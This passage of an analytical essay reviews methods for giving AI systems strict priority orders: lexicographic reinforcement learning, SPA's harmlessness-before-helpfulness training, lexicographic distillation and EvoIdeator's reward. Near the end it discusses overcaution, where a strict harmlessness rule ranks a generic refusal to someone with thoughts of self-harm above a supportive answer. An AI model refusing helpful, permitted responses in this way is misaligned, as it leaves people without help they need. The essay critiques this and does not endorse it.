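where preventing a death is again worth 1. This function values 20 trillion headaches at about 0.71 of a death. It grows very slowly but has no ceiling, and at about 300 quadrillion headaches it passes 1. A learner who chose the bounded value because it looked simpler would be relying on an assumption about choices the official never made.

The distinction between strong and weak superiority also affects what a learner can refute. If a person deliberately lets someone die to relieve some number of headaches, that one choice refutes the claim that she treats preventing deaths as strongly superior to relieving headaches. Weak superiority requires only that, for some number of deaths, no number of headaches is enough to outweigh them. Finitely many choices can't refute this, because that number of deaths could be larger than any she has traded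 for headaches. Even if she once let ten people die to relieve a trillion headaches, she might hold that no number of headaches could outweigh eleven deaths.

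## Supplying the priority order instead of learning it

Engineers who want a machine to follow a strict priority order usually state the order themselves and train the machine to act on it, rather than inferring it from choices. This avoids the problem of inferring the order from finite data, but training may not enforce the order, and the order may not match what people want.

### Lexicographic reinforcement learning

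A single reward cannot generally rank all policies in a strict order of priorities, so Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, keep the rewards separate. For each reward, the agent estimates how much of it each action will eventually bring. It then chooses an action as follows:

1. Find the action with the highest estimate for the first reward, and discard every action that falls short of it by more than a small amount τ.
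2. Do the same for the second reward with the actions that remain, and so on down the list.
3. Pick at random among the actions left at the end.

The slack τ is necessary because the estimates contain errors. Two equally safe actions would almost never get exactly equal estimates, so without slack the first reward would determine nearly every choice.

Slack also permits small trades. In the earlier example, drug A relieves two headaches and drug C relieves three, both with no risk of death, while drug B relieves ten but kills one patient in 10,000. With a slack of 1/20,000 of a death, the agent discards B and prescribes C. With a slack of 1.5/10,000, it keeps all three drugs and prescribes B.

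The agent's choice can then depend on drugs it doesn't prescribe. Suppose drug D relieves 20 headaches and kills two patients in 10,000. If only B and D are available, their risks differ by less than 1.5 in 10,000, so the agent prescribes D. If C is also available, D is too risky compared with C, and the agent prescribes B. This violates the consistency condition from Fishburn's exercise, so no single ranking of the drugs explains both choices.

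Skalse and colleagues prove that the agent converges to the lexically best policy under several conditions. For example, it must try every action in every state infinitely often, and τ must be smaller than the smallest difference in value between two actions. They call this limit on τ "quite strong", because designers generally can't know the smallest difference in advance. (As written, the condition also excludes exact ties, which are the only cases where the second reward matters, but the proof needs only the smallest non-zero difference.)

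For any larger τ, they prove that the agent's eventual loss on the first reward is at most τ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.99 and a slack τ of 1/20,000 of a death, the limit is 1/200 of an expected death, a hundred times the slack. Huemer similarly objected to risk thresholds because risks that are acceptable one at a time can add up.

A second version of the method adjusts the policy directly. It improves the second objective while requiring the first to stay close to the level it has already reached. Each update follows a weighted sum of the objectives, and the weight on the first rises when that objective drops too low. The designer doesn't have to choose this weight because training keeps adjusting it.

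Skalse and colleagues tested both versions on three simulated tasks, with safety first and performance second. In a grid with unsafe squares, the first version was the safest method but earned no reward. At a busy road junction, cars trained with every method they tried collided about as often as a car driving at random, but learned to collect more reward. They call this failing gracefully. A lexical order requires this behavior if the car can't find a safer way to drive, since the options then tie on safety. A designer who wanted the car to stay put unless it could cross safely would need a constraint instead.

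### Harmlessness before helpfulness

Huang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *SPA*, apply a stated order to language models. They put harmlessness above helpfulness for questions where a bad answer could have severe consequences, such as what to do about thoughts of self-harm. (In one dataset, they put honesty first instead.)

Huang and colleagues use no human comparisons for training. The model writes three or five answers to each prompt, scores each from 1 to 10 on harmlessness and helpfulness, and then writes an improved answer. They keep a prompt only if the improved answer beats all the others on both scores, and they drop prompts whose scores vary too much or too little. They then pair up the answers and choose the more harmless one in each pair, or the more helpful one if the two are equally harmless. Training makes the model more likely to produce the chosen answers.

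With whole-number scores, a weighted sum can also produce this order. Helpfulness scores differ by at most 9, so by the *M*/*m* argument any weight on harmlessness above 9 gives the same ranking. Huang and colleagues prove a similar result with a larger weight, and use it to argue that their method captures the lexical order. But their proof about training is for a different loss function from the one they used.

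The priority order influences training less than one might expect. The improved answer scores higher on both goals, so pairs that include it never involve a trade-off between them. The method also gives more weight to pairs with a larger difference in total score. If one answer scores 9 for harmlessness and 4 for helpfulness, and another scores 6 and 7, the order ranks the first higher, but the pair has no effect on training because both totals are 13.

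The main experiments used GPT-4o to score answers to 500 test prompts. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on the SafeRLHF dataset.

| Model | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.62 | 5.23 |
| SPA | 9.90 | 7.14 |
| SPA with another loss function (DPO) | 9.96 | 5.80 |
| Reward Soups, weights 9 to 1 | 9.90 | 6.17 |

SPA improved both scores, but the comparison with Reward Soups suggests that the lexical order was not the main reason. In that comparison, Huang and colleagues ranked the training answers by nine times harmlessness plus helpfulness. On a scale from 1 to 10, this gives the same ranking as the lexical order, except that it ties two answers when one scores one point higher on harmlessness and the other scores nine points higher on helpfulness. The two methods therefore ranked answers almost identically, so SPA's advantage probably came from the improved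 answers and the filtering.

A strict priority for harmlessness would also favour the DPO version over the full method, since 9.96 is higher than 9.90. The full method is better overall only if a point of harmlessness is worth less than about 22 points of helpfulness. Huang and colleagues compare SPA with other methods using weighted averages, with weights of 5, 10 and 20 on harmlessness. The difference of 0.06 may be noise, but preferring the full method for its much greater helpfulness still means trading harmlessness for helpfulness.

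Average scores are a weak test of a priority. An average of 9.90 over 500 prompts could include five answers that score 1, if nearly all the others score 10. Testing whether the model gives harmlessness priority would require prompts where a less harmless answer would be much more helpful.

### Correct answers before short ones

In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, Jang, Campos and Qi (2026) train a model to solve mathematics problems. They rank correct answers first and brevity last, because they think good presentation cannot make up for a wrong answer. In the longer of their two priority orders, the goals in between are valid reasoning, checking the answer and avoiding dead ends.

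They first train specialist models for different goals. A student model then writes solutions and learns to imitate the specialists, a process called distillation. They enforce the order in two ways:

- **Routing.** The method checks each solution against the goals in order, and the specialist for the first goal it fails becomes the teacher. A wrong answer always fails the first check. On the later goals, a solution fails if it scores below the average for the same problem.
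- **Projection.** If the teacher's correction pulls against what a higher-priority specialist would recommend, the method removes the conflicting part.

They measured how much of each specialist's improvement the student kept. Zero means no better than the original model, and 100 means as good as the best specialist. These are the results with four specialists on three mathematics competitions:

| Goal, in order of priority | Full method | Routing only | Random teachers |
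|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 91% | 54% | −54% |
| Valid reasoning | 89% | 70% | −2% |
| Checking | −7% | −18% | −40% |
| Avoiding dead ends | −2% | 4% | 54% |
| Brevity | 28% | 40% | 76% |

Random teachers gave much shorter solutions but made the answers less accurate, so the order clearly affected what the student learned. The evidence for projection is weaker, because the jump from 54 to 91 per cent corresponds to about 1.5 percentage points of accuracy and each version was trained only once.

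A rival method that used a weighted sum with equal weights cut the average solution from about 16,300 tokens to 6,200, but accuracy fell from 71 to 56 per cent. Accuracy was 61 per cent with a weight of 5 on correctness and 70 per cent with a weight of 25. These results show that low weights on correctness fail, but not that every weight would, and Jang and colleagues report none above 25.

They describe their method as a "local heuristic" that doesn't guarantee the best lexical result. Removing a conflict with one specialist can reintroduce a conflict with another. They also warn that strict routing can leave the later specialists with too few solutions, because a solution must pass every earlier check before reaching them.

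### A "lexicographic" reward that can favour the lesser goals

*EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a small language model to propose research ideas. A judge model checks each idea against nine yes/no criteria. Five are primary (grounding, feasibility, problem, risk and method) and four are secondary (writing, innovation, length and layout). Let *p* be the number of primary criteria an idea meets and *s* the number of secondary ones. The reward is

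$$r = \begin{cases} p & \text{if } p \ge 4,\\ p+s & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The paper calls this reward lexicographic and states that it "strictly prioritizes scientific rigor". A few examples show that it doesn't:

| Primary criteria met | Secondary criteria met | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 |

The highest possible reward, 7, goes to an idea that fails two of the five primary criteria. If the idea is revised to meet one of those two, its reward drops to 4. An idea that meets only one primary criterion can tie with one that meets all five. The reward also ignores secondary criteria once an idea meets four primary ones, although a lexical ranking would use them to break ties.

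A weighted sum would have worked. With five points for each primary criterion and one for each secondary criterion, an extra primary criterion outweighs all four secondary ones.

The trained model improved on all five primary criteria, but this is not evidence of a priority. After one round of feedback, its ideas met about 3.2 primary criteria on average, compared with 2.7 for the untrained model, and the reward counts every criterion equally when an idea meets fewer than four of them. *EvoIdeator* attributes weak scores on innovation and length to the priority for rigour, but innovation rose from 41 to 47 per cent. Of the three reported secondary scores, only length fell.

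### Other options

A designer who doesn't want to impose an order can ask people about choices beyond the tested range. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* similarly generates new demonstrations to learn more about a constraint. The questions need to cover only the trades the system will face, but the designer may misjudge what those are. Hess and colleagues also warn that very large offers can make a survey unrealistic.

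Asking for principles and reasons can help with cases that nobody has faced. Killi and colleagues, for example, used travellers' reports of how much an attribute mattered to interpret their one-sided choices. Reasons can also show that a refusal isn't evidence of a lexical priority, as when the official turns down a billion headaches because she doesn't believe the programme could relieve that many. But people overstate their principles, as Baron and Leshner found when they asked for counterexamples. The designer therefore has to ask about exceptions too, which takes longer and may influence the answers.

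The designer could also keep every model that fits the choices and have the system ask a person whenever the models' predictions differ. Yaman and colleagues did part of this by sampling many attribute orders that fit and combining their predictions by vote. A vote can hide disagreement, so a cautious system would act alone only when all the predictions matched. Suppose the official has refused every offer up to 1,000 headaches per death. The lexical model and every constant rate that fits predict that she would refuse 500, so the system can act. At 5,000, the lexical model predicts that she would refuse, but a constant rate of 2,000 predicts that she would accept, so the system asks her.

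Asking is the safest option when someone has time to answer, but the system would have to ask about every trade larger than the largest one the official has refused. It would also need a default for emergencies, and that default would again favour one model over the others.

### When the stated order is wrong

The main objection to stating a priority is that people may not hold the priority they state. In the wheat experiment and in American liver allocation, people were willing to make trades that their stated rules forbade. A system that followed those rules exactly would refuse such trades.

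The drawback could be serious in the cases that motivated SPA. Huang and colleagues worry that a generic refusal may make someone with thoughts of self-harm feel dismissed. But under their order, a refusal that scores 10 for harmlessness and 1 for helpfulness beats a supportive answer that scores 9 and 10. The one-point difference could also be a scoring error. In their comparison, GPT-4o's judgments agreed with human ones 76 to 94 per cent of the time, depending on the model, dataset and goal.

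The designer could treat a one-point difference in harmlessness as a tie, but that would turn the priority into a threshold model. Three answers might have harmlessness and helpfulness scores of (10, 4), (9, 6) and (8, 8). The second beats the first and the third beats the second, because each is more helpful and only one point less harmless. But the first beats the third, which is two points less harmless. These preferences form the same kind of cycle as in Tversky's gambles.

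A designer may still have good reasons to impose a strict order. A company might not trust its model to judge when a dangerous answer is worth the risk, even if its users would accept some risk themselves. A strict rule is also easier for outsiders to criticise than a weight hidden in a reward model. An order imposed for these reasons is a safety policy, and the company should defend it by its consequences rather than claim to have inferred it from people's choices.
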